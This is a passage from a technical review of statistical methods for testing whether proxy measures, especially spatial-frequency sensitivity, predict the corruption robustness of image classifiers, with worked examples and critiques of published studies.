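- Family B: (6, 70), (7, 68), (8, 66)

Across all six networks, Pearson's $r$ between the proxy and robustness is about 0.89. Within each family, however, it is −1, so robustness falls as the proxy rises. Someone who used the proxy to choose a network from family B would pick the least robust of the three.

The simplest check on a correlation is a confidence interval. Fisher's transformation puts $r$ on a scale where its sampling error is roughly normal,

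$$z=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{95\% interval: } z\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}},$$

where $n$ is the number of models. Applying $r=\tanh z$ to both ends converts the interval back. The six networks give an interval from 0.27 to 0.99, which is wide but excludes zero. Twelve models, the number in Ho and colleagues' clustering study, would give an $r$ of 0.7 an interval from 0.21 to 0.91. With 100 models, the interval would run from 0.58 to 0.79.

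Small subgroups are even less informative. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a cell-biology benchmark for AI models, reports an $r$ of 0.94 between multiple-choice and open-answer scores across eleven models, but only 0.21 among the four proprietary ones. Fisher's formula gives those four an interval from −0.94 to 0.97, which is too wide to tell whether the relation holds among proprietary models.

A permutation test needs fewer assumptions about the shape of the data. The researcher shuffles the robustness scores among the models many times and recomputes the correlation after each shuffle. If $B$ is the number of shuffles and $r_b$ the correlation after shuffle $b$, then

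$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: r_b\ge r\}}{1+B}.$$

Six networks have only 720 possible orders, so it is easy to check them all. Of these, 36 give a correlation at least as high as the observed one, so the one-sided $p$ is 0.05. A researcher who has tried 40 proxies should record the highest of the 40 correlations after each shuffle, and compare the highest observed correlation with those values.

Both tests treat the networks as independent, but networks from one family share an architecture or training data. Shuffling scores only within families corrects for this in the permutation test. In the example, this leaves 36 arrangements, and the observed one has the lowest correlation.

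### Holding clean accuracy fixed

A proxy may correlate with robustness only because both rise with clean accuracy. Partial correlation removes the linear effect of clean accuracy from each. Write $r_{my}$ for the correlation between proxy and outcome, $r_{ma}$ for the one between proxy and clean accuracy, and $r_{ya}$ for the one between outcome and clean accuracy. Then

$$r_{my\cdot a}=\frac{r_{my}-r_{ma}\,r_{ya}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ma}^2)(1-r_{ya}^2)}}.$$

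If the proxy correlates at 0.7 with robustness, and clean accuracy correlates at 0.8 with each of them, the partial correlation controlling for clean accuracy is $(0.7-0.64)/0.36$, or about 0.17. Clean accuracy therefore accounts for almost all of the proxy's apparent success. The confidence interval for a partial correlation uses $n-4$ instead of $n-3$, so it is slightly wider.

The formula assumes linear relationships. If robustness curves upward with clean accuracy, the formula removes only part of clean accuracy's effect, and the rest can be attributed to the proxy. Rescaling the accuracies beforehand with the probit or logit function reduces this problem. Wenzel and colleagues' adjusted scores also correct for clean error, but only in the outcome.

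### Does it work inside a family?

Clean accuracy is only one of the things that can produce a misleading correlation. Extra training data in family B, for example, could have raised both the proxy and the robustness. A direct way to check is to subtract each family's mean from its members' values and correlate what remains:

$$r_{\text{within}}=\mathrm{corr}\big(m_i-\bar m_{g(i)},\;y_i-\bar y_{g(i)}\big),$$

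where $m_i$ is the proxy for network $i$, $y_i$ is its robustness and $g(i)$ is its family. The six networks have a within-family correlation of −1. The correlation between the family means is 1, but two points always lie on a straight line, so it means nothing. The number of families limits the evidence in a between-family comparison, however many networks each family contains.

*Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (2026) used this split to test scores meant to predict how useful synthetic data will be. The best score had a correlation of 0.89 across seven family means and 0.52 within families, where no other score stayed above 0.5.

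In real networks, the relationship between a measure and accuracy can also reverse completely when groups are pooled, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, examined 54 networks trained to read digits in street photographs. One of their measures was the average exponent of a power law fitted to each layer's weights. Among networks of the same depth, the exponent fell as test accuracy rose, but when they pooled the depths, it rose with accuracy. The size of the weights showed the opposite pattern, rising with accuracy at a given depth and falling across the pooled networks. The outcome here was ordinary test accuracy, but the same reversal could occur with accuracy on corrupted images.

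Model sets that mix architectures are a weak basis for claims about a single property. When *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) restricted its model set to ResNet-50 networks, many previously reported correlations disappeared. A correlation that holds in several model families may also fail in another. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tested measures of how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises a network. Results for three model families agreed, but a fourth, GoogLeNet, often had correlations of the opposite sign.

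### Predicting families and corruptions left out of the fit

A stricter test is to predict the robustness of networks that had no influence on the fitted line. The researcher leaves out one family, fits a line to the others, predicts the missing family and repeats this for every family. The typical error, in accuracy points, is

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\hat\alpha_{-g(i)}-\hat\beta_{-g(i)}\,m_i\Big)^2},$$

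where $\hat\alpha_{-g(i)}$ and $\hat\beta_{-g(i)}$ are the intercept and slope of the line fitted without network $i$'s family. A line through family A predicts 40%, 38% and 36% for the networks of family B, which actually score 70%, 68% and 66%. Every prediction is 30 points too low. Using family A's average of 48% for all three would have been closer. A line fitted to all six networks, by contrast, has a typical error of only 4.7 points on the same six.

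The test within families is still needed alongside this one. Suppose there is also a family C with the pairs (11, 90), (12, 88) and (13, 86). A line fitted to families A and B predicts C with a typical error of about 6 points, which is useful for a rough estimate of a new family's robustness, but the proxy ranks the networks within C backwards.

Some papers leave out a family and recompute the correlation among the remaining models. *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (2026) did this for the relation between accuracy and a measure of robustness to image scale, and found that $r$ stayed between −0.92 and −0.85. This check rules out a correlation that depends on one unusual family. It cannot detect a reversal within families, because the correlation is still at least 0.89 when any one of A, B and C is left out. It also doesn't test how well the relation would predict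 results for the omitted family.

A proxy's prediction error can vary greatly between new model families. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) predicted models' missing benchmark scores from a few known ones. On most sets of benchmarks, its predictions were less accurate for unseen families than in ordinary cross-validation, where the fit includes relatives of the test models. On one set, $R^2$ was 0.87 for one left-out family and 0.32 for another. A proxy study should therefore report the error for each family as well as the average, and the error when predicting from clean accuracy alone.

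Leaving out corruptions tests whether a proxy works for conditions that nobody used to develop it. For each corruption $c$, the researcher chooses the proxy and its free parameters using only the other corruptions, and then correlates the proxy with accuracy under $c$. Gaussian, shot and impulse noise are so similar that leaving out only one makes the test too easy, so the whole noise group should be left out together. Rank correlation is the better statistic because corruptions differ in difficulty, and a line fitted to mild ones will overestimate accuracy on a harsh one even if the proxy ranks the models perfectly.

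A proxy can rank models better than another and still have a larger error in points. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) predicted language models' benchmark scores from a small share of the questions. On left-out model families, one method had a larger typical error than another (3.3 against 2.6 points) but ranked the models slightly better (a Kendall coefficient of 0.74 against 0.73).

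### Varying one training setting at a time

Family labels group networks crudely, because two networks in one family can still differ in many ways. To avoid this, Jiang and colleagues trained their own networks. They gave each of seven training settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width) three values and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, 2,187 in total. Their outcome was the generalization gap, the difference between test error and training error.

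For each setting, they collected groups of networks that differed in that setting and nothing else. They computed Kendall's $\tau$ between the measure and the gap in each group and averaged over the groups to get $\psi_i$ for setting $i$. The overall score is the average over the seven settings,

$$\Psi=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\psi_i.$$

For example, Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that records a network's depth perfectly but is otherwise random would reach a $\tau$ of 0.36 over all their networks, because depth strongly affects the gap. Its $\Psi$ would be only 0.11, since it predicts nothing when one of the other six settings varies. The best sharpness measure in their main results had a $\Psi$ of 0.52. For comparison, ranking the networks by their true gap plus random noise of two percentage points gave a $\Psi$ of 0.49.

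They also used conditional mutual information to look for a link that the training settings do not explain. For every pair of networks, let $V_m$ record which one has the higher measure and $V_g$ which one has the larger gap. Mutual information, $I$, is the amount by which knowing $V_m$ reduces the uncertainty about $V_g$. They computed it with a set $S$ of training settings already known, divided by the uncertainty $H$ that those settings leave, and took the lowest value over all sets of at most two settings:

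$$K(m)=\min_{|S|\le 2}\frac{I(V_m;V_g\mid U_S)}{H(V_g\mid U_S)}.$$

Here $U_S$ stands for the values of the settings in $S$. A measure that only reflects depth gets a $K$ of zero, because it adds no information once depth is known. A network's parameter count scored 0.00. The best sharpness measure scored 0.054, about the same as the true gap with five points of noise added.

$K$ is limited evidence of a causal link. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that three or more settings together can still produce the association, and that conditioning on all seven leaves no uncertainty for the proxy to explain. $K$ also ignores the direction of the association, so a measure based on the largest singular values of the weights scored well even though it ranked the networks backwards. Showing that the proxy itself matters requires intervening on it.

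To use this method for corruptions, researchers would train a similar grid and replace the gap with accuracy on corrupted images. Published networks would not work because they differ in many settings at once. The grid would also have to include data augmentation, which strongly affects corruption robustness. Jiang and colleagues trained every network to the same low training loss so that a measure could not succeed just by reflecting how far training had gone, but augmentation prevents some networks from reaching that loss. Stopping all networks at the same clean accuracy might be a better rule for corruptions, since it would also rule out the most obvious competing explanation, that the measure only tracks clean accuracy.

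### Judging a measure by its worst cases

A high average can hide a training change for which the measure is always wrong. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore proposed judging a measure by its worst result. They trained 10,000 networks with ten random seeds for each combination of settings. An environment $e$, in their terms, is a pair of combinations that differ in one setting, for example a depth of two blocks against three. Its sign-error is

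$$\mathrm{SE}(e)=\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\operatorname{sign}(m-m')\,\operatorname{sign}(g-g')\Big],$$

where $m$ and $g$ are the measure and the gap of a network from one side of the pair, and $m'$ and $g'$ those of a network from the other. The average runs over random seeds. A sign-error of 0 means that the measure always predicts which network has the larger gap, 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means it is always wrong. The robust sign-error is the maximum over all environments.

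All 24 measures tested had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that each measure wrongly predicted the effect of at least one change of setting with every seed. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but nearly all failed to predict the effect of changes in depth. On street-number images alone, some measures correctly predicted the effect of every change in depth.

The maximum sign-error is too harsh a standard for most uses, because one bad environment among thousands is enough to produce the worst possible score. Dziugaite and colleagues also report the 90th percentile of the sign-errors and look for groups of environments in which a measure is reliable. This is the more useful part of their method for choosing a proxy, because it shows which comparisons the proxy can support.

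The calculation has to exclude pairs of networks whose true order is uncertain. They kept a pair only if

$$\left(1-2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}\right)^2>0.5,$$

where $n$ is now the number of test images and $\varepsilon$ is half the observed difference between the two gaps. With 10,000 images, two networks must differ by about two percentage points. This removed most comparisons between networks of different widths: only 328 of 4,000 environments remained.

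For a corruption proxy, each environment would combine a training change with a corruption. A change can raise accuracy under noise and lower it under blur, and a proxy with only one value per network cannot predict both. The worst-case score would reveal this failure, but an average over corruptions might hide it. Researchers would need to train with several seeds for every combination of settings, which is feasible on CIFAR-10 but takes a great deal of compute on ImageNet.

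In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to CIFAR-10-C and its companion set of gradually changing images, CIFAR-10-P. In one of their three architectures, many measures were near or below chance at predicting the effect of changing the learning rate, but a broad range of measures did better for weight decay. They also used the measures to choose networks and scored each choice by normalized regret, which is 0 for the best network in a group and 1 for the worst. The best measure, a form of sharpness, had an average regret of 0.13, compared with 0.18 for clean validation accuracy and 0.39 for random choice. The 95% intervals for sharpness and clean accuracy overlap, so the advantage of sharpness is uncertain.

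"Best" in that study meant the smallest drop from training accuracy to accuracy on the altered images, which can favour a network that is poor on both. Nakai and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they had not chosen beforehand the training-loss limit for including networks. They did not test on left-out corruption types.

### Measuring every model the same way

All of these tests assume that the numbers are comparable across networks. Published networks often come with different preprocessing, as Chou and colleagues note of the ones they used. This matters more for corrupted images than for clean ones, because shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels and removes some of the noise. Two networks with different resizing steps are therefore not tested on the same corruption. A study should give all networks the same corrupted files with the same resizing and cropping, and change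 only the scaling of pixel values to suit each network. If a network needs a different image size, the study should report this.

The report also has to include random variation. An accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points when measured on 50,000 images, and about 1.6 points on 1,000 images. Averaging over 75 corruptions reduces this error less than averaging over 75 independent samples would, because all 75 versions come from the same photographs.

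Retraining a network with a different random seed also adds variation. According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), Picard found in 2021 that the clean ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50 networks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points over 50 seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that training runs with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images sometimes differed significantly on shifted ones, and *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found similar sensitivity to the seed in medical imaging and language processing. One network per training method is therefore not enough to measure small differences in robustness between methods.

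Noise in either quantity usually weakens the correlation between them. If the errors are independent, then approximately

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_m\,\rho_y},$$

where $\rho_m$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the proxy and the outcome, meaning the correlation between repeated measurements of each. With reliabilities of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.9 appears as 0.72. Networks within one family differ less from one another, so the same amount of noise lowers both reliabilities and can make a sound proxy look weak there. Repeated measurements allow researchers to separate this effect from a real failure of the proxy.

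## Does sensitivity to spatial frequency predict corruption robustness?

Several proxies for corruption robustness build on the earlier argument that a classifier relying on fine detail is vulnerable to noise. The argument works well for noise, but rankings of classifiers based on it are often wrong for fog and low contrast, so a frequency proxy's success depends heavily on which corruptions the test contains.

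### Why noise damages fine detail first

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped patterns. Each pattern has a direction, a spatial frequency (how many stripes fit across the image), an amplitude (how strong the stripes are) and a phase (where the stripes lie). The energy at a given frequency is the squared amplitude there.

In photographs, energy falls steeply as frequency $f$ rises. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) divided a photograph into fifteen patches and found that energy was proportional to $f^{-2.0\pm0.1}$ at low frequencies. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) also found an exponent close to −2, in patches from a standard image collection. Researchers have known of this pattern since at least 1987, according to *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025). One explanation is that photographs are collages of separate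 objects whose sizes follow a power law.

White noise adds an independent random number to every pixel, and its energy is the same on average at every frequency. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore roughly

$$\mathrm{SNR}(f)=\frac{\text{energy of the image at } f}{\text{energy of the noise at } f}\approx\frac{A}{s^2f^2},$$

where $A$ depends on the image and $s^2$ is the variance of the noise. Doubling the frequency cuts the ratio to a quarter, and a tenfold increase cuts it to a hundredth.

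Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, measured this ratio for several corruptions, each scaled to 10% of the image's energy. The ratio fell as frequency increased for white noise, Poisson noise, salt-and-pepper noise and Gaussian blur. Blur only removes detail, mostly at high frequencies.

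A small example shows what this does to a classifier. Suppose a linear classifier separates two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, using two independent features. The low-frequency feature averages $10y$, with a standard deviation of 10 within each class. The high-frequency feature averages $y$, with a standard deviation of 1. The first has 100 times the energy of the second, as the $1/f^2$ rule gives for a tenfold difference in frequency, yet on clean images the two are equally informative. With weights $w_L$ and $w_H$, and a corruption that adds random variation with standard deviations $s_L$ and $s_H$, accuracy is

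$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{10\,w_L+w_H}{\sqrt{w_L^2\,(100+s_L^2)+w_H^2\,(1+s_H^2)}}\right).$$

White noise adds variation with the same standard deviation, here 2, to both features. This is small compared with the low-frequency feature's 10, but it obscures the high-frequency feature. The last column of the table replaces the white noise with interference only at low frequencies, with a standard deviation of 20.

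| Features used | Clean accuracy (%) | White noise (%) | Low-frequency interference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency only | 84.1 | 83.7 | 67.3 |
| High-frequency only | 84.1 | 67.3 | 84.1 |
| Both, best weights for clean images | 92.1 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
| Both, best weights for noisy images | 88.2 | 85.9 | 70.5 |

Training on clean images favors the use of fine detail, which raises accuracy from 84.1% to 92.1%. Under noise, however, a classifier trained this way does worse than one that uses no fine detail.

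### Fog and contrast reverse the prediction

Fog acts mostly at low frequencies, so it corresponds to the low-frequency interference in the example, which leaves the high-frequency feature intact. Compared with the classifier weighted for clean images, the one weighted for noisy images is 6.7 points more accurate under noise but 8.8 points less accurate under low-frequency interference. A measure of reliance on low frequencies should therefore correlate positively with accuracy under noise and negatively with accuracy in fog.

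The signal-to-noise argument does not by itself explain why real networks lose accuracy at low contrast. Lowering the contrast shrinks the stripes at every frequency by the same factor, so the change has the same spectrum as the photograph, with most of its energy at low frequencies. The ratio of signal to change is then the same at every frequency, so the argument gives no reason to prefer coarse or fine features. The linear classifier above would not change its answers, because shrinking both features by the same factor leaves the sign of its score unchanged.

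### The trade-off in trained networks

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found the predicted trade-off in real networks. They trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 in several ways: normally, with Gaussian noise added to the training images, with adversarial training, and with a low-pass filter that removes high frequencies from every image. They also trained it with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, but removed the brightness and contrast changes because the test contains those. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five severities. To calculate the mCE in the last row, they divided by the errors of the normally trained network instead of AlexNet's.

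| Test | Normal | Noise-trained | Adversarial | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96 | 94 | 87 | 92 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 74 | 78 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 88 | 76 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 82 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 69 | 95 |
| Average, all 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 83 | 86 |
| mCE (lower is better) | 100 | 98 | 108 | 89 | 64 |

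Noise training raised accuracy under shot noise by 24 points but lowered it by 18 points in fog and 25 at low contrast. Whether it improved robustness overall depends on the score. Average accuracy rose by almost six points, while mCE hardly changed, because mCE measures errors relative to the normal network's. That network makes few errors in fog, so an increase in the error rate from 10% to 28% has a large effect on mCE. Adversarial training improved average accuracy but worsened mCE. A proxy that measured only reliance on low frequencies could therefore look useful or useless depending on which score it was compared with.

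Yin and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, where they tested 12 of the 15 corruptions. Noise training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 45% to 70% and lowered it in fog from 57% to 47%. A high-pass filter, which removes low frequencies, raised accuracy in fog to 65% and lowered it under Gaussian noise to 40%. On CIFAR-10, a high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, but more under noise than in fog.

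Yin and colleagues used a Fourier heat map to show how sensitive a network is to each spatial frequency. They added a striped pattern of fixed strength to test images, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for every frequency and direction. The normally trained CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the very lowest. On images with random noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the normally trained network had less than half the error rate of the other two networks.

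A heat map requires a separate test for each pattern. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) get a similar profile from the gradient of the network with respect to the pixels. Applying the Fourier transform to this gradient gives, in one step, the network's response to a very faint pattern at each frequency. They found that the profile depended on the dataset, training method and architecture.

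One experiment by Yin and colleagues counts strongly against using such profiles as a proxy for robustness to fog. They trained a network on random noise with the same average energy as fog at every frequency. Its heat map improved, showing less sensitivity to low-frequency patterns, but its accuracy in the thickest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for the normal network. It was also less accurate at every milder severity. A proxy based on the heat map would therefore have ranked the two networks the wrong way round. Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies are harder for a network to learn to ignore than high ones, because they contain so much of a photograph's content. Another possible reason is that fog has a spatial structure that random noise with the same spectrum lacks.

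Networks trained with AutoAugment are hard to place on a single scale from "low-frequency" to "high-frequency". AutoAugment improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions, including fog, contrast and all the noises, so its advantage cannot come from giving up robustness at one end of the spectrum to gain it at the other. Its heat map on ImageNet showed relatively good robustness from low to middle frequencies. A proxy would need at least the whole frequency profile to capture this, and the fog experiment shows that even the whole profile can mislead.

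### Hybrid images

A heat map measures how much a disturbance at some frequency harms a classifier. Another approach is to ask which frequencies the classifier uses when they disagree. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, did this with hybrid images, in four steps:

1. Take two images from different classes, for example a ship and a dog.
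2. Choose a mixing frequency. Keep the ship's frequencies up to that point and the dog's frequencies above it, and combine them into one picture.
3. Record how often the network answers with the class of the low-frequency image and how often with the class of the high-frequency image.
4. Raise the mixing frequency until the two answers are equally common. This point is the reversal frequency.

As the mixing frequency rises, the picture goes from almost entirely the dog to almost entirely the ship. A low reversal frequency means the network needs only the ship's coarsest content to classify the picture as a ship, so it relies strongly on low frequencies.

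The study began with networks trained to resemble animal brains. One was trained to classify images while matching how similar recordings from the visual cortex of mice were for different images. On a scale where 1 is roughly the finest detail an image can hold, its reversal frequency was 0.371, compared with 0.528 for an ordinary network. It was also more robust to corruptions, especially noise. Training a similar network with recordings from monkeys lowered the reversal frequency by less, from 0.426 to 0.376.

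Li and colleagues then compared 17 networks on colour CIFAR-10 images: six ordinary ones, seven with adversarial training, two trained for robustness to corruptions, and two with fixed preprocessing. All 11 robust networks had lower reversal frequencies than the ordinary ones and were more accurate on CIFAR-10-C. This is encouraging, but much of the pattern is a difference between two groups, because most of the robust networks were trained to be robust. Among the robust networks, the relation did not hold in the same direction. Those with adversarial training relied on low frequencies but were less accurate on corrupted images than the other robust networks.

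Li and colleagues placed a fixed Gaussian blur in front of a network and trained the network on the blurred images, repeating this with blur widths from one to three pixels. More blur lowered the reversal frequency, and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was highest with a moderate blur. These networks differed only in the blur, so they provide better evidence than a comparison of published networks. They support the claim that relying less on fine detail can improve average robustness. Most of the other networks lay close to the curve traced by the blurred ones, but the two trained for corruptions did not.

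Because that curve bends, a lower reversal frequency predicts better robustness among networks that use too much fine detail, but worse robustness among those that already use too little. Correlation coefficients, including rank correlations, suit only relations that run in one direction throughout. One could instead score networks by their distance from the best reversal frequency, but the best value depends on the corruptions in the test. Li and colleagues class five of the 15 corruptions as low-frequency (snow, frost, fog, brightness and contrast), seven as medium and three as high. A test set with more fog and less blur would move the best value towards fine detail.

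The results on ImageNet were weaker. Six networks trained for robustness to corruptions again had lower reversal frequencies than the ordinary network and higher accuracy on ImageNet-C. Two adversarially trained networks also had lower reversal frequencies, but they were less accurate than the ordinary network on corrupted images. Li and colleagues attribute this to their low clean accuracy, which is plausible and means that the proxy must be used together with clean accuracy. The networks also lay further from the blur curve than on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet networks trained with blur started from the weights of an ordinary network, so the original training may have influenced which frequencies they used. A stricter comparison would hold the architecture fixed across many training methods, as a later study did with 48 networks.

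### Dividing the credit among frequency bands

Luo and colleagues measure how much each range of frequencies contributes to a network's correct answers. Their method, I-ASIDE, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. I-ASIDE applies this rule to divide credit among eight frequency bands, from coarse to fine.

For each of the 256 possible combinations of bands, the method filters the test images so that only those bands remain, and runs the network on the results. The value $v(S)$ of a combination $S$ is the average log-probability that the network gives to the correct class, minus the same quantity when no bands remain. The credit for band $i$ is its average contribution when added to the combinations that lack it:

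$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{1}{M}\binom{M-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $M=8$ is the number of bands and $|S|$ the number of bands in the combination. Suppose there were only two bands, with a value of 3 for the low one alone, 1 for the high one alone and 5 for both. The low band adds 3 when it comes first and 4 when it comes second, so its credit is 3.5. The high band adds 1 or 2, so its credit is 1.5. The credits sum to 5, the value of the whole image.

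I-ASIDE then subtracts the smallest credit from all eight and rescales them to sum to 1. To get a single score, it multiplies them by weights that shrink with frequency, $1,\beta,\beta^2,\dots,\beta^7$, adds them up, and measures how far the total is from that of a network with equal credit in every band:

$$\text{score}=\left|\frac{\bar\beta^{\top}\bar\psi-\eta}{1-\eta}\right|.$$

Here $\bar\psi$ is the vector of rescaled credits, $\bar\beta$ is the vector of weights divided by its Euclidean length, and $\eta$ is the total when all bands get equal credit. With $\beta=0.75$, the lowest band has a weight of 1 and the highest has a weight of about 0.13.

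The absolute value is an odd choice because a network that used only the highest band would score 0.30, although in theory it should be extremely fragile. A network that split its credit equally between the lowest and highest bands would score only 0.11. This is not a problem if all the networks in the comparison rely more on low frequencies than on high ones, but one cannot tell from the score alone whether they do.

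Luo and colleagues used 200 images to compute the score for well-known ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to recent transformers. The score correlated with published mCE values and with the average change in the probability of the correct class under white noise, Gaussian blur and two adversarial attacks. Computing it takes 51,200 evaluations (256 versions of each image), or about one pass over the ImageNet validation set, compared with 75 passes for the full corruption test.

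These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, partly because Luo and colleagues chose $\beta = 0.75$ for giving the best correlation with robustness. The reported agreement is therefore the best result of a search, on the same kind of data that the score is supposed to predict. But they tuned only one parameter, and any $\beta$ between 0 and 1 gives more weight to lower bands, so the choice probably exaggerates the correlation but doesn't account for all of it.

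Two other features of the design favour the score. The separate tests covered white noise and blur, for which the theory predicts success, but not fog or contrast. The models also range from AlexNet to networks far more accurate on clean images, and the comparison does not control for clean accuracy. The transformers formed a separate cluster with high robustness, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between model families.

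### Mixing amplitudes and phases

In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) instead changed an image gradually and measured how consistent a network's prediction remained. The method relies on the difference between an image's amplitudes, which set the strength of each frequency, and its phases, which determine where its stripes line up and therefore where its edges are. A person can usually still recognise the object after the amplitudes are replaced, but not after the phases are replaced.

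An amplitude path starts from one clean test image and borrows amplitudes from another, chosen at random. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the amplitudes of the two images, each picture on the path keeps the phases of the first and has amplitudes

$$(1-\lambda)\,a_0+\lambda\,a_1,$$

with $\lambda$ rising from 0 to 1 over 100 pictures. A phase path does the same with the phases and keeps the amplitudes. On CIFAR-10 the mixing covers only the lowest 40% of frequencies. On ImageNet it covers all frequencies for amplitude and the lowest 20% for phase. In the first version of the paper, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues explain that they set these limits by looking at the pictures, to make sure that mixed amplitudes preserved the object and mixed phases did not.

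They summarise a network's behaviour along a path in two ways. Consistent distance is the position of the first picture that the network classifies differently from the original, from 1 to 100. High-frequency fraction treats the 100 predicted probabilities for each class as a signal and takes its Fourier transform. With $\bar P(\nu)$ for the amplitude of that signal at frequency $\nu$, averaged over classes,

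$$\text{high-frequency fraction}=\frac{\sum_{\nu>0.1\,\nu_{\max}}\bar P(\nu)}{\sum_{\nu}\bar P(\nu)}.$$

"Frequency" means how rapidly the predictions change along the path, not how fine the detail in the image is. A robust network should have a low fraction and a long consistent distance. Neither measure needs labels, which is a practical advantage, but a network that predicted the same class for every image would score perfectly on both.

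The ImageNet part of the study covered 66 models, of which 33 were CLIP models, 28 were standard networks and five had training meant to improve robustness. The table gives the $R^2$ between each measure and accuracy on three of the ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Corruption | Models | Clean accuracy | Amplitude, high-frequency fraction | Amplitude, consistent distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | CLIP | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
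| Contrast | Other | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Defocus blur | CLIP | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Defocus blur | Other | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| Gaussian noise | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gaussian noise | Other | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.93 |

Among the CLIP models, the amplitude measures predict robustness clearly better than clean accuracy does. This holds even for contrast, a low-frequency corruption for which reliance on low frequencies is a poor predictor. For contrast, clean accuracy leaves 40% of the variation in robustness unexplained, while the high-frequency fraction alone leaves 5%. Adding that fraction to clean accuracy would therefore remove at least seven-eighths of the unexplained variation.

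The same measure explained almost none of the variation in robustness among the other ImageNet models. For the phase version, those models were more accurate on corrupted images when their predictions fluctuated more along phase paths, which is the opposite of the relation among CLIP models. A proxy whose correlation with robustness changes sign between sets of models is unsafe for comparing a new kind of model.

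In the CIFAR-10 part, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues pruned 50% to 95% of the weights in three architectures by several methods and fitted a separate line for each architecture. Clean accuracy predicted accuracy under brightness changes very well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.89 to 0.97 depending on the type of pruning. Under Gaussian noise, the average $R^2$ was only 0.10 to 0.47. The highest of these values came from networks made by selecting weights from a random starting network, and among these networks, those with higher clean accuracy did worse under noise.

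The amplitude measures did not fill this gap. Their $R^2$ under Gaussian noise was between 0.09 and 0.47, about the same as for clean accuracy. In the main CIFAR-10 results, clean accuracy had a higher $R^2$ than the amplitude high-frequency fraction wherever the fraction's $R^2$ was above 0.7. The Jacobian norm, a measure of gradient size, was rarely a good predictor either.

How well both predictors worked depended on the training data. Among networks trained without augmentation, the $R^2$ under Gaussian noise was 0.23 for clean accuracy and 0.25 for the amplitude fraction. Among networks trained on images with Gaussian noise, the values were 0.94 and 0.79. Likewise, training with AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each image, raised both values for defocus blur. These proxies predict best when the training images and the corrupted images have similar frequency content, so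 they are least reliable for unanticipated corruptions. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that no measure, including clean accuracy, was consistently the best.

### How independent are the 33 CLIP models?

The strongest results in that study come from 33 models that nobody trained separately. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced the method that produced them. It starts from a CLIP model with weights $\theta_0$ and a copy with further training on ImageNet, with weights $\theta_1$. It then averages the two sets of weights,

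$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1,$$

for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Three CLIP architectures with 11 mixtures each make 33 models. Behind them are only six sets of trained weights, and three of those began as copies of the other three.

Averaging the weights of two networks usually gives a useless network. It works here because the two share part of their training, and accuracy stays high all the way along the line between them. However, neighbouring mixtures are nearly the same model, which is a drawback for a correlation study. As $\alpha$ rises, robustness changes smoothly, and so does almost any other property, so the two tend to correlate even if they are unrelated. For example, over 11 evenly spaced mixtures, a property proportional to $\alpha$ and another proportional to $\alpha^2$ have an $R^2$ of 0.93.

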